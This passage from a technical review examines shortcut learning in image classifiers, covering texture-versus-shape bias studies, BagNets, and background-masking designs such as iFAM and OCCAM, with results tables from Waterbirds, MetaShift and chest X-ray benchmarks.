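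Later pretraining methods have raised the baseline further. DINOv2 is a vision transformer pretrained on a large collection of unlabeled images. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025) used it as a baseline for iFAM, which hides the background from the classifier. On Waterbirds, DINOv2 reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.5% with its pretrained weights frozen and 95.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. The fine-tuned version outperformed all the earlier robustness methods in the comparison, including group DRO at 90.6%, although those methods used an older and smaller network. A transformer of the same size pretrained on ImageNet did not outperform them.

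The masking design reached 97.0%, a gain of 1.2 percentage points over fine-tuned DINOv2. Its 33-point lead over the 63.7% listed for standard training of an older network also reflects the stronger pretrained network, so it doesn't isolate the effect of masking. The gain from a readable design that uses a strong pretrained network should therefore be measured against that same network after ordinary fine-tuning.

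## Texture, shape and small receptive fields

Some shortcuts are features of the object itself. Fur helps to identify a cat in most photographs, but a line drawing has no fur, and noise or fog can hide it while leaving the outline visible. For a network that must handle such pictures, texture is a spurious feature and shape is a task-relevant one. Researchers disagree about how much convolutional networks rely on texture, whether their architecture is the cause, and whether relying on shape makes a network more robust.

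### The cue-conflict test

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested networks and people on pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. The source pictures were 160 photographs of objects on a white background, ten from each of 16 categories, and 48 pictures of textures, three per category. The texture pictures showed skin or fur for animals, and many bottles filling the frame for the bottle category. A style-transfer algorithm merged pairs of pictures by adjusting an image until its layout matched the object and its surface statistics matched the texture. This produced 1,280 test images.

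People and networks assigned each image to one of the 16 categories. Shape bias is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either the shape or the texture:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

The formula for shape bias ignores answers that match neither shape nor texture. People had a shape bias of 95.9%. Among convolutional networks, it was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

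Geirhos and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with every photograph repainted in the style of a random painting. Texture no longer predicts the label in these images, and the network's shape bias rose from 22% to 81%. Since the architecture was the same, they concluded that the texture bias came from the training data.

### BagNets

The receptive field of a unit in a network is the part of the image that can affect that unit. In an ordinary ResNet-50, the receptive fields of the last layers can cover the whole image. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) replaced most of ResNet-50's 3 × 3 filters with 1 × 1 filters, which do not combine neighbouring positions. The resulting networks, called BagNets, have receptive fields of 9, 17 or 33 pixels on a side, in images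 224 pixels wide.

A BagNet computes 2,048 features for each patch, and a linear classifier turns these into one score per class. The image's score for a class is the average of its patch scores for that class. A map of the patch scores therefore shows exactly how much each part of the image contributed to the decision, whereas most heatmaps are estimates made after training. The way the network turns a patch's pixels into a score is still as hard to interpret as in any other network.

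The same constraint prevents the model from using global shape. Averaging the evidence across patches ignores where the patches are, so a picture of five unconnected wheels would provide more evidence for "bicycle" than a photograph of a real bicycle.

BagNets were nevertheless quite accurate on ImageNet. Brendel and Bethge reported that the correct label was among the five highest-scoring classes for 87.6% of images with 33-pixel patches and 80.5% with 17-pixel patches, about the level of AlexNet. Geirhos and colleagues obtained similar figures and also tested the networks on stylised images:

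| Network | Trained and tested on ImageNet | Trained on ImageNet, tested on stylised images | Trained and tested on stylised images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 16.4% | 79.0% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 86.4% | 4.2% | 48.9% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 80.3% | 2.5% | 29.3% |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 70.0% | 1.4% | 10.0% |

The middle column shows robustness to a change of texture. ResNet-50 kept 18% of its original accuracy, the BagNet with the largest patches kept 5%, and the one with the smallest kept 2%. In this first test of the link between readability and robustness, the more readable BagNets were less robust than ResNet-50, because restricting them to small patches made their decisions traceable but also removed the features that survive a change of texture.

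BagNets' heatmaps made shortcuts visible. The models often recognised a tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because people tend to hold the fish up for the photograph. Brendel and Bethge used the heatmaps to find such errors but did not try to correct them.

The heatmaps also helped explain ordinary networks. When the researchers masked the 100 small squares (about 13% of the image) that the 17-pixel BagNet rated most important, the average probability that a ResNet-50 gave its leading class fell to 0.26. The probability stayed at 0.38 or higher when they instead masked squares chosen by any of four standard explanation methods applied to the ResNet-50 itself. So the two networks seem to use many of the same local features.

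### Problems with the test

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the conclusion that many people drew from the cue-conflict test, that convolutional networks have an inherent texture bias. They find three flaws:

- The "texture" in the images also carries colour and pieces of shape, such as parts of a chair's outline.
- The texture fills the background as well as the object, so it covers more of the image than the shape does.
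- People answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's silhouette, which may have steered them towards shape.

The original study gives some support to the second objection. In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues put the texture only inside the object's silhouette, and the networks' texture bias weakened, though the researchers considered these images harder to interpret. In another control, people told to choose the texture still showed a substantial shape bias, but the icons could have influenced those answers too.

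Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, add that many of the images are hard to recognise. When convolutional networks could choose among all their ImageNet classes, they named the shape correctly 4% of the time and the texture 21%. People agreed fairly well about the shapes but poorly about the textures, which may partly explain why they rarely chose the texture in the original test.

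Kim and colleagues also criticise the formula for shape bias. A network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has a shape bias of 80%, the same as one that gets 80% and 20% right. Shape bias can therefore rise merely because a network has become worse at recognising textures.

### Removing one feature at a time

Burgert and colleagues measured how much accuracy a network loses when one kind of feature is suppressed. They altered 800 ImageNet pictures from 16 categories in four ways. Cutting a picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the tiles disrupts global shape. A 6 × 6 grid also disrupts local shape, the shape of parts. A bilateral filter suppresses texture by smoothing surfaces while keeping strong edges, and conversion to greyscale removes colour. Twenty people saw the same pictures for 200 milliseconds each and chose from a list of written category names.

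The table shows retained accuracy, which is accuracy on the altered pictures divided by accuracy on the originals.

| | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
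| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| ViT | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the standard ResNet-50 relies mainly on local shape. But comparing its 80% after smoothing with its 28% after shuffling is not quite fair, because the two alterations differ in strength. By the researchers' measurements, the bilateral filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. Stronger smoothing might have reduced the network's performance more. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between tiles, which could reduce performance for reasons other than the loss of shape.

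The comparison with people is safer, because they saw images altered in the same ways. A standard ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy than people did when local shape was suppressed, but it also lost more than they did when texture was suppressed.

These results are compatible with those from BagNets. The largest BagNet uses 33-pixel squares of the picture. The tiles of a 6 × 6 grid are about 37 pixels wide, and fewer than 3% of possible 33-pixel squares fit inside a single tile, so shuffling the tiles would break up most of them. Many of the features that BagNets use, such as beaks, eyes and fingers, are local shapes rather than textures. An ordinary ResNet-50 also kept 83% of its accuracy when pictures were cut into nine pieces and shuffled, so it can often classify pictures without the overall outline.

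### Architecture or training

The two ResNet-50s in the table have the same architecture, but the modern training recipe, with more varied image alterations and a longer schedule, raised the accuracy retained without local shape from 28% to 62%. Some of this gain may be specific to the test, because modern recipes include alterations that resemble the test's shuffling.

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, traced much of the texture bias to how researchers prepare the training images. It is standard to train on a random crop of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of it, which often removes part of the object's outline. Training on centre crops instead raised a ResNet-50's shape bias in the cue-conflict test from 19.5% to 28.4%.

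They then combined larger random crops with colour distortion, blur and noise, applied these changes more often and trained for longer. Shape bias reached 62.2%. The network also became better at recognising shapes, giving the shape answer for 38.3% of the images, up from 11.7%, while texture answers fell from 48.4% to 23.3%. Accuracy on sketches rose from 22.4% to 30.5%, but accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

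Architecture made less difference. Hermann and colleagues measured a shape bias of 23.2% for a ResNet-50 and 20.2% for a version that used local attention instead of convolution. They also found that a texture-biased network still contains information about shape. A simple linear classifier using the internal activity of a trained ResNet-50 could identify the shape in cue-conflict images 66.2% of the time and the texture 80.9% of the time. As with the birds in Waterbirds, the network had learned the task-relevant feature but gave it too little weight.

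Architecture may matter, although the evidence does not support the claim that convolution itself causes texture bias. EfficientNet, MobileNetV3 and ConvMixer still relied heavily on local shape despite modern training, and Burgert and colleagues suggest that the models' design or limited capacity may be responsible.

It is not clear that vision transformers differ fundamentally from convolutional networks. The standard ViT in the suppression test performed much like the ResNet-50 with modern training, although it has more than three times as many parameters. CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, came closest to people.

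*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) examined whether recent transformers internally separate objects from backgrounds by shape. Most did, and several still did with randomised textures. This shows that the models represent shape, but not how much they use it to classify images.

A small experiment in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) suggests that using a transformer is not enough to make a model rely on shape rather than texture. The experiment used images altered by an attack on a convolutional network, which had destroyed the texture but left part of the edges. Earlier research had found transformers to be more shape-biased, so the paper predicted that a transformer would handle these images better than a second convolutional network. Instead, at all but the weakest attack strengths, the transformer kept a smaller share of its normal accuracy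 than the second convolutional network did, by 8 to 11 percentage points. The transformer was very small and had trained only on CIFAR-10, so the result may not apply to large pretrained models.

### Designs that add shape

InBiaseD, a method by Gowda, Zonooz and Arani (2022), in *InBiaseD*, uses a second network to teach the first one about shape. One ResNet-18 receives photographs. The other receives edge maps of the same photographs, made with a Sobel filter, which measures how sharply brightness changes from one pixel to the next. The first network minimises

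L = L_cls + λ · KL(p, p_edge) + γ · ‖z − z_edge‖²

Here L_cls is the ordinary classification loss. The second term measures the difference between the two networks' predicted probabilities, p and p_edge, and the third term measures the distance between their internal features, z and z_edge. The weights λ and γ control how strongly these differences are penalized. The second network is trained with a corresponding loss, and only the first network is needed after training.

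Gowda and colleagues tested the method on three datasets with artificial shortcuts. In the first, every class of photograph had its own tint during training. In the second, the colours of handwritten digits revealed the label. In the third, the task was to tell men from women in CelebA, using a training set where all the women were blond and none of the men were. They also trained networks on ordinary photographs and tested them on drawings and other renditions (ImageNet-R) and on images with noise, blur and similar corruptions (ImageNet-C). As a control, they trained a pair of networks that both received photographs.

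| Test | Ordinary training | Two networks, both on photographs | InBiaseD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tinted photographs | 14.7% | 13.7% | 57.3% |
| Coloured digits | 9.9% | 9.9% | 57.3% |
| CelebA, hair colour | 66.1% | 68.4% | 71.8% |
| ImageNet-R | 15.1% | 15.2% | 17.6% |
| ImageNet-C | 21.9% | 21.7% | 23.4% |

The control shows that the large gains came from the edge maps, not from having two networks. But all three shortcuts were colours, and an edge map removes most colour information, so the designers had in effect chosen a second input that lacked the shortcut. The gains were much smaller on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C, where the shift was not a change of colour alone. An edge map would still show the bamboo behind a landbird, so there is little reason to expect the same benefit on Waterbirds.

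Another approach imitates the development of human eyesight. Newborns see blurred, low-contrast images with weak colours. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (2025), Lu, Thorat and colleagues compiled measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 and altered the training images to match. In one main version, each pass through the data covered two months of development. All test images were sharp.

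On a collection of 1.5 million images, a normally trained ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63.0%. The version tuned most strongly for shape reached a shape bias of 0.90, near the human range. A milder version reached 0.70 and had a slightly higher accuracy than the normal network, 65.0%, so increasing shape bias need not reduce accuracy.

Contrast mattered more than blur, which earlier research of this kind had concentrated on. Imitating only the development of contrast sensitivity gave a shape bias of 0.73, while imitating only the development of sharpness gave 0.41. Shuffling the developmental stages in time also lowered shape bias.

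Lu and colleagues also ran a test that does not depend on style transfer, using scenes whose elements together form a large abstract shape. An ordinary ResNet-50 identified the shape in 8.7% of images, and the network trained for shape identified it in 36.2%. A ResNet-50 trained on stylised images reached only 14.3%, although such networks are among the most shape-biased by the cue-conflict measure. A network with high shape bias may therefore ignore texture without being much better at combining parts into a whole.

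*Perceptual Inductive Bias Is What You Need Before Contrastive Learning* (2025) adds a pretraining stage based on human perception before a network learns from unlabelled images. One version of the method, RelfCL, had a higher shape bias than competing approaches but still chose texture more often than shape.

### Shape bias and robustness

Geirhos and colleagues argued that noise and bad weather distort textures more than shapes, so a shape-based network should be more robust. Training on ordinary and stylised images together lowered the error score on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 69.3. But the network trained only on stylised images, which had a shape bias of 81%, scored 77.3, slightly worse than the network trained only on ordinary images. It was less sensitive to noise but more sensitive to most kinds of blur.

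Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) separated the effect of shape from that of varied styles in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* They trained ResNet-18 networks on 20 ImageNet classes, adding edge maps, stylised photographs or stylised edge maps to the ordinary photographs. All the networks were about 87% accurate on uncorrupted photographs. The table shows their answers on 100 cue-conflict images, the shape bias calculated from those answers, and their average accuracy on 15 kinds of corruption.

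| Added training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

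Training with edge maps more than tripled shape bias but slightly reduced accuracy on corrupted images. Of the five networks trained with added images, the most robust had the lowest shape bias. Every network trained on varied styles was more robust than the two that were not. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles causes the robustness and that shape bias is mostly a by-product.

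Their argument depends partly on how one measures shape bias. They call the network trained with edge maps more shape-biased than the one trained with stylised photographs because it gave more shape answers (46 against 34). The usual formula also counts texture answers, and it reverses the order because the network trained with stylised photographs gave almost none. Under either measure, training with edge maps increased shape bias without improving robustness, so it remains a counterexample.

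Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, compared 48 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in how they were trained. Networks with more shape bias were less accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and shape bias did not predict performance across different kinds of distribution shift. Hermann and colleagues had found that shape bias rose with ImageNet accuracy across architectures, but Gavrikov and Keuper report that many such correlations disappear once the architecture is fixed. Better architectures may therefore have improved both shape bias and accuracy without one causing the other.

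Other researchers still find that encouraging models to use shape helps. *Robustifying Deep Vision Models Through Shape Sensitization* (2022) introduces training images designed to encourage the use of whole shapes. It reports that measures of shape use correlate with robustness and accuracy across models, and that the method raised the ImageNet accuracy of vision transformers by more than five percentage points. These results show that the training images helped, but a correlation across models does not establish that the use of shape was the reason.

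Relying on shape helps most clearly when the shift removes texture. *Informative Dropout for Robust Representation Learning* (2020) describes InfoDrop, a method for making networks rely less on texture, and tests it on a ResNet-50 trained only on photographs. InfoDrop raised accuracy from 36.7% to 54.3% on sketches and from 34.3% to 41.4% on cartoons, but only from 73.7% to 74.1% on art.

For other tasks, texture may be the relevant feature. When Burgert and colleagues repeated their suppression tests on aerial and satellite images, smoothing away texture greatly reduced accuracy on all five datasets, while shuffling reduced it less than it had on everyday photographs. Farmland and residential areas have characteristic surface patterns but no fixed outline. A design that forces a network to rely on shape could make it worse at recognising them.

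## Masking the background

A BagNet limits how much of the picture each feature can cover, but it still uses all of it, including the sea behind a gull. A mask instead limits which parts the classifier can use, so if only the bird remains, a rule based on the background no longer works. This requires a way to find the bird, and no information from the removed regions may reach the answer in some other way.

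### The background gap

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) built ImageNet-9, a test set that measures how much classifiers depend on backgrounds. It covers nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, vehicle and insect, with 450 test images each. The researchers cut the objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs. In the Mixed-Same version, the new background comes from a picture of the same class, so a fish gets the background of another fish. In Mixed-Rand, it comes from a picture of a random class.

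background gap = accuracy on Mixed-Same − accuracy on Mixed-Rand

Pasting leaves rough edges in both versions, so the difference in accuracy between them mostly reflects the backgrounds. A ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet scored 82.3% and 76.3%, a gap of 6.0 points. The same architecture trained only on the nine classes had a gap of 14.3 points. Xiao and colleagues could not fully explain why the second gap was larger, because neither finer classes nor more data reduced it by much. They also searched for the worst background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the network predict the background's class instead of the object's. Training on randomly mixed backgrounds almost closed the gap but lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs.

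Some mismatched backgrounds reduce accuracy more than others. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, pasted objects onto 1,137 backgrounds and ranked each combination by how much the object's class differs from that of the background's original object. They treated two classes as close if ten ImageNet classifiers had similar last-layer weights for them. In all 35 models tested, accuracy fell as the distance grew, by about 9 to 19 points between the closest and the most distant combinations. CLIP showed the same trend. A minority of backgrounds, often scenes with human surroundings, had the opposite effect. Distances taken from a dictionary-like hierarchy of word meanings gave a different curve, so the steady decline also depends on how distance is measured.

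Bersch and colleagues then examined the internals of one vision transformer. In some of its errors, many image patches still indicated the right object. Re-ranking the answers by these patches raised accuracy by 5.7 points on the images they analysed. But in most of the additional errors at large distances, few patches indicated the object at all.

Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, used noise instead of new backgrounds. They added it either to the object or to the background and compared the resulting accuracies, a_fg and a_bg, whose average is ā:

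relative foreground sensitivity = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 · min(ā, 1 − ā))

The value is positive if noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background. A network with 80% accuracy under background noise and 60% under object noise would score 0.2 / 0.6, or about 0.33. On average, most models depended more on the object, but for ships and birds, background noise often lowered accuracy more.

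### Early and late masking

Early masking removes image regions before the classifier processes them. Late masking lets the network process the whole picture and then discards the features at background positions. Let x be the image, m a mask that is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, h the layers that extract features and g the final classifier. Then

- early masking: y = g(h(x ⊙ m))
- late masking: y = g(h(x) ⊙ m′)

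where ⊙ multiplies position by position and m′ is the mask at the lower resolution of the features.

In *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2023) compared the two. They trained networks to recognise 200 bird species in CUB, the dataset that supplied the birds for Waterbirds, and tested them on the same species in front of Waterbirds backgrounds. A segmentation network, which labels each pixel as bird or background, provided the masks. The table shows accuracy on the new backgrounds after fine-tuning all layers.

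| Network | No mask | Late mask | Early mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B (convolutional) | 76.2% | 78.4% | 87.0% |
| ViT-B (transformer, DINOv2 pretraining) | 68.4% | 74.8% | 88.8% |

With the pretrained layers frozen, late masking improved the convolutional network by 12 points but did not improve the transformer. This is probably because convolutional features mostly describe nearby pixels, while a transformer's patches exchange information across the whole image from the first layer. In a smaller ConvNeXt, earlier masking worked better. Accuracy was 77.2% with the mask after the last stage, 81.2% with it one stage earlier, and 88.0% with it on the image itself.

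The same group later tested correct masks on the two-class Waterbirds task, in *Inherently Faithful Attention Maps for Vision Transformers* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025). Worst-group accuracy was 97.2% with early masking and 84.0% with late masking. Fine-tuned DINOv2 with no mask did better than late masking, even though the mask outlined the bird correctly.

Aniraj and colleagues identify two leaks in late masking. A late-masked network typically describes the image by an average over its N patches,

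z = (1/N) Σ sᵢhᵢ

where hᵢ is the feature of patch i and sᵢ is its mask value. Setting sᵢ to 0 for a patch of water removes that patch's own feature. But the features of the bird patches have already absorbed information about the water in earlier layers, and they stay in the average.

Soft masks cause the second leak because their values lie between 0 and 1 and never reach 0. If 40 of 196 patches show the bird and have a mask value of 0.95, while the other 156 have a value of 0.05, the background patches still make up 7.8 of the total weight of 45.8, or 17%.

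### How iFAM works

iFAM, the design that the 2025 paper introduces, closes both leaks with two vision transformers in sequence. The first processes the whole image and divides it into K object parts and a background. It uses PDiscoFormer, an earlier method by the same researchers, which learns one prototype per part, a vector that represents the part's typical features. The method gives each patch a set of soft weights according to its similarity to the prototypes. It learns from image labels and from extra loss terms that shape the parts, without any outlines of objects.

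iFAM then makes the mask binary. Each patch goes entirely to one part or to the background, and the K parts together form the selected region, with sᵢ = 1 inside it and sᵢ = 0 outside. A hard choice of this kind has no useful gradient, so training uses the binary mask to compute the answer and the soft weights to compute the updates. In this way, errors in the final answer can still improve the first stage.

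The second transformer classifies the image using only the selected patches. In an ordinary transformer, each patch has a query, a key and a value, three vectors computed from its features. The match between one patch's query and another's key determines how much of the other's value it takes in. iFAM adds a mask matrix M to these scores in every layer:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√D + M) V

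Mᵢⱼ = −∞ if sᵢ = 0 or sⱼ = 0, and 0 otherwise

Here K stands for the keys, not the number of parts, and D is the dimension of the vectors. The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the results, so a score of −∞ gives an attention weight of exactly zero. The table shows one bird patch's attention weights for three patches with scores of 2, 1 and 3.

| Patch | Score | Ordinary attention | Attention with the water masked |
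|---|---|---|---|
| Head of the bird | 2 | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| Wing of the bird | 1 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| Water | 3 | 0.67 | 0 |

During training, iFAM also drops each part with probability 0.3, so the second stage cannot rely on a single part and learns to work when one is missing.

### What iFAM gains

iFAM's gain on Waterbirds was small, but other tests left more room for improvement. In MetaShift, the task is to tell cats from dogs. The training pictures mostly show dogs outdoors and cats indoors, and the test pictures are all indoors. SIIM-ACR contains chest X-rays, some of which show a collapsed lung. Many of these also show a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment, so the network can learn to detect the tube. For SIIM-ACR, Aniraj and colleagues report AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 50%, and the worst-group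 figure covers images without the tube shortcut.

| Test | No mask | Late mask (PDiscoFormer) | iFAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaShift, worst-group accuracy, 4 parts | 76.8% | 75.5% | 88.6% |
| 200 bird species on new backgrounds, 4 parts | 68.4% | 76.0% | 86.1% |
| SIIM-ACR, worst-group AUC, 8 parts | 54.3% | 48.1% | 65.9% |

The bird result is close to the 88.8% that early masking reached with a segmentation network trained on outlines. On ImageNet-9, iFAM had a background gap of 2.4 points, compared with 6.0 for a DINOv2 model of the same size. But DINOv2 is a weak baseline for this test, since a transformer of that size trained only on ImageNet had a gap of 4.6 points. Strong pretraining therefore does not always reduce dependence on backgrounds.

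The researchers removed one component of iFAM at a time to measure the two leaks separately. Removing the second stage made iFAM a late-masking method and lowered worst-group accuracy on MetaShift from 88.6% to 75.5%. Replacing the binary masks with soft ones lowered it only to 86.3%. The mixing of information in deep features therefore seems to be the much larger problem.

iFAM's advantage over late masking depends on the number of parts. With eight parts on MetaShift, PDiscoFormer reached 83.6% and iFAM 78.8%. iFAM also needs more computation. When its second stage keeps 30% of the patches, it uses about 22.8 billion operations per image instead of 17.5 billion.

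### Removing parts after training

The eight-part version did badly on MetaShift because one of its parts covered indoor furnishings. A person can see this by looking at the part maps of a few images, since a part tends to cover the same kind of content throughout the dataset. Dropping that part from the second stage's input raised worst-group accuracy from 78.8% to 81.7% without retraining. Dropping any other part made no difference or lowered accuracy.

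A second, automatic correction treats a patch as background if its features are further from the part's prototype than those of 99% of the training patches assigned to that part. Together, the two corrections raised the result to 83.0%, still below the 88.6% that the four-part version achieved without correction.

On the X-rays, one part covered the centre of the chest, where collapsed lungs rarely appear but tubes often do. Removing it raised worst-group AUC from 65.9% to 67.3% but lowered average AUC from 92.1% to 90.6%. With both corrections, worst-group AUC was 69.0%. The same two corrections raised PDiscoFormer's worst-group AUC only from 48.1% to 48.2%. PDiscoFormer also produces maps of parts, but it applies its mask late, so the other features still contain information from a removed part. Readable maps therefore helped with correction only when the network depended on the regions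 they showed.

### Classifying segmented objects

General-purpose segmentation models can now outline most objects in a picture, so a classifier does not have to learn to produce masks itself. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) uses such a model in OCCAM, a method unrelated to OccamNets. OCCAM obtains a mask for every object, places each object on a grey background, crops the picture around it and passes it to CLIP. It then selects one object and returns CLIP's label for it. None of these steps requires further training.

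The method depends on selecting the right object. For their main results, the researchers chose the object to which CLIP gave the highest probability of the correct label. Because this requires knowing the label, they present it as a test of the masks and not as a practical method. Their label-free alternative selects the object using the average uncertainty of five CLIP models. The table gives results for a large CLIP transformer, with worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds and UrbanCars and ordinary accuracy for the other two datasets.

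| Test | No mask | Object chosen without the label | Object chosen with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 83.6% | 86.8% | 96.0% |
| UrbanCars | 87.2% | 95.2% | 100.0% |
| ImageNet-9, random backgrounds | 91.9% | 88.6% | 95.2% |
| ImageNet-D, unusual backgrounds | 17.6% | 60.4% | 68.0% |

Using the label to choose the object could inflate the results, because a patch of ocean might give "waterbird" the highest probability. This error occurred five times in a sample of 100 Waterbirds images, and true outlines of the birds gave 96.7%. The masks are therefore good enough on Waterbirds, and most of the remaining errors come from choosing the wrong object. On ImageNet-9, choosing without the label was worse than using no mask. Choosing the object with CLIP's most confident prediction was also worse on Waterbirds, at 78.6%.

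OCCAM can also show how much of a drop in accuracy is due to backgrounds. CounterAnimals contains photographs of animals in common surroundings, such as polar bears on snow, and in uncommon ones, such as polar bears on dirt. CLIP was 15.0 points more accurate on the common set. Removing the backgrounds reduced the gap to 8.5 points. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that the animals in the uncommon set may be harder to recognise for reasons other than their surroundings.

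### Inhibited attention

A network could also learn to reduce the influence of irrelevant patches without removing them. In *Inhibited Self-Attention* (van der Wal, Strisciuglio and Azzopardi, 2026), each row of attention scores S gives two sets of weights. The usual softmax favours patches with high scores, and a second softmax of the negated scores favours patches with low ones. The method subtracts the second from the first:

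Ã = max(softmax(S) − α · softmax(−S), ε)

The method then divides each row by its sum so that the weights again add up to 1. The network learns the strength α, which starts at 1, and ε is a tiny positive number. The formula doesn't distinguish objects from backgrounds, so with α = 1 and the scores from the table above, nearly all the attention would go to the water, which has the highest score. Because the method shifts attention further towards whatever scores highest, it helps only if training already leads the network to score the object above the background.

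In the experiments, attention became more concentrated on objects, but accuracy improved only slightly. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 81.6% to 83.8% for one transformer and from 81.5% to 83.5% for another. The researchers also added a watermark of Chinese characters to the test images, a feature that networks associate with the class "carton". This lowered the first transformer's accuracy by 10.0 points with ordinary attention and by 9.3 points with inhibited attention, a difference within the variation between runs. More attention on the object is therefore weak evidence that a network has stopped using shortcuts.

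### What a selector learns from labels

iFAM's first stage receives the whole image, so it could learn to select a strip of water instead of the bird if both predict the label. Aniraj and colleagues tested a version with a single part and without the loss terms that shape it. Its worst-group accuracy on MetaShift was 79.1%, compared with 86.9% for the single-part version with those terms.

Much of iFAM's robustness comes from assumptions about what an object looks like in a photograph. One, built into a loss term, is that the background is more likely to be near the edges of the picture. The researchers had to switch that term off for the X-rays, where a collapsed lung can appear near the edge. These assumptions play the same role as the marked birds that Roder and Schweighofer used, but are more general.

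A selector can also encode the label in the shape of the mask. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves that a selector trained together with a classifier can do this by choosing at most one feature per example, provided there are at least as many features as classes. In Waterbirds, the selector could recognise the ocean, then keep only the top left patch for waterbirds and only the bottom right patch for landbirds. The classifier could then predict the label from the patch's position alone. The map would look easy to interpret but would hide that the decision rested on the ocean.

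iFAM's attention mask does not rule this out. It blocks the content of the removed patches, but the first stage chose the mask after processing them. Even an honest outline carries some information. When Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects against black and tested it on pictures with the objects removed, it was right about 23% of the time, where guessing would give 11%. They attribute this to the size of the filled-in area, which gives a clue to the size of the missing object.

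One remedy is to make it hard for the classifier to tell what the selector removed. Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, replace the removed part of each feature with a random value instead of a fixed one such as zero:

zⱼ = mⱼxⱼ + (1 − mⱼ)x̂ⱼ

Here mⱼ is the selector's weight for feature j, xⱼ is the real value and x̂ⱼ is drawn at random from the values that the feature takes in the data. With an all-or-nothing mask, leakage would be impossible if the replacements were also plausible given the features that remain. Ellinson and colleagues draw each replacement independently, which is easier but loses that guarantee. They found no leakage in their experiments, which mainly used tables of numbers. In photographs, independent random pixels would be easy to recognise as replacements, so the method would need a way to generate plausible scenery. It also doesn't stop a selector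 from selecting the water pixels themselves.

### When the background is evidence

Masking the background can remove information that a model needs. Xiao and colleagues estimate that their networks needed the background to classify about 35% of the ImageNet-9 images correctly, and they note that it can be necessary when an object is blurred or distorted. In tests by Bersch and colleagues, placing objects on black, white or noise backgrounds lowered accuracy by about 12 to 16 points.

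Part of such a loss comes from the unfamiliar look of cut-out objects. In the 2023 experiments on bird species, a ConvNeXt-B with frozen pretrained layers had an accuracy of 88.0% on ordinary CUB photographs and 77.5% when the researchers masked only the test images. Masking the training images as well raised accuracy to 85.7%. After fine-tuning all layers, accuracy was slightly higher with masking (90.3%) than without it (89.6%). The background therefore seems to add little to bird species identification once a network has been trained on masked images.

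Where context helps, a model could classify the object and its background separately and combine the results. In one experiment in *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* (2024), a classifier for the object and one for the background each reached 97.8% on the ordinary test set, and a learned combination reached 99.0%. But *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (2025) reports that learned combinations work best when training and test data are similar, and that they do not generalise well to other situations. This is expected if the combination learns to rely on backgrounds that happen to predict the class in training.

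### Spurious features on the object

The limit of masking is clearest on the X-rays. With correct boxes around the relevant region, worst-group AUC was 72.0%, while average AUC was 92.4%. A chest tube can lie across the part of the lung that a doctor needs to examine, so a mask that keeps the evidence of disease may also keep the tube. Masking can likewise leave in shortcuts that are part of an object's colour or texture, such as a cat's fur. Removing these shortcuts requires constraining the features a model uses rather than the regions it sees.

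## Concept bottlenecks in image classification

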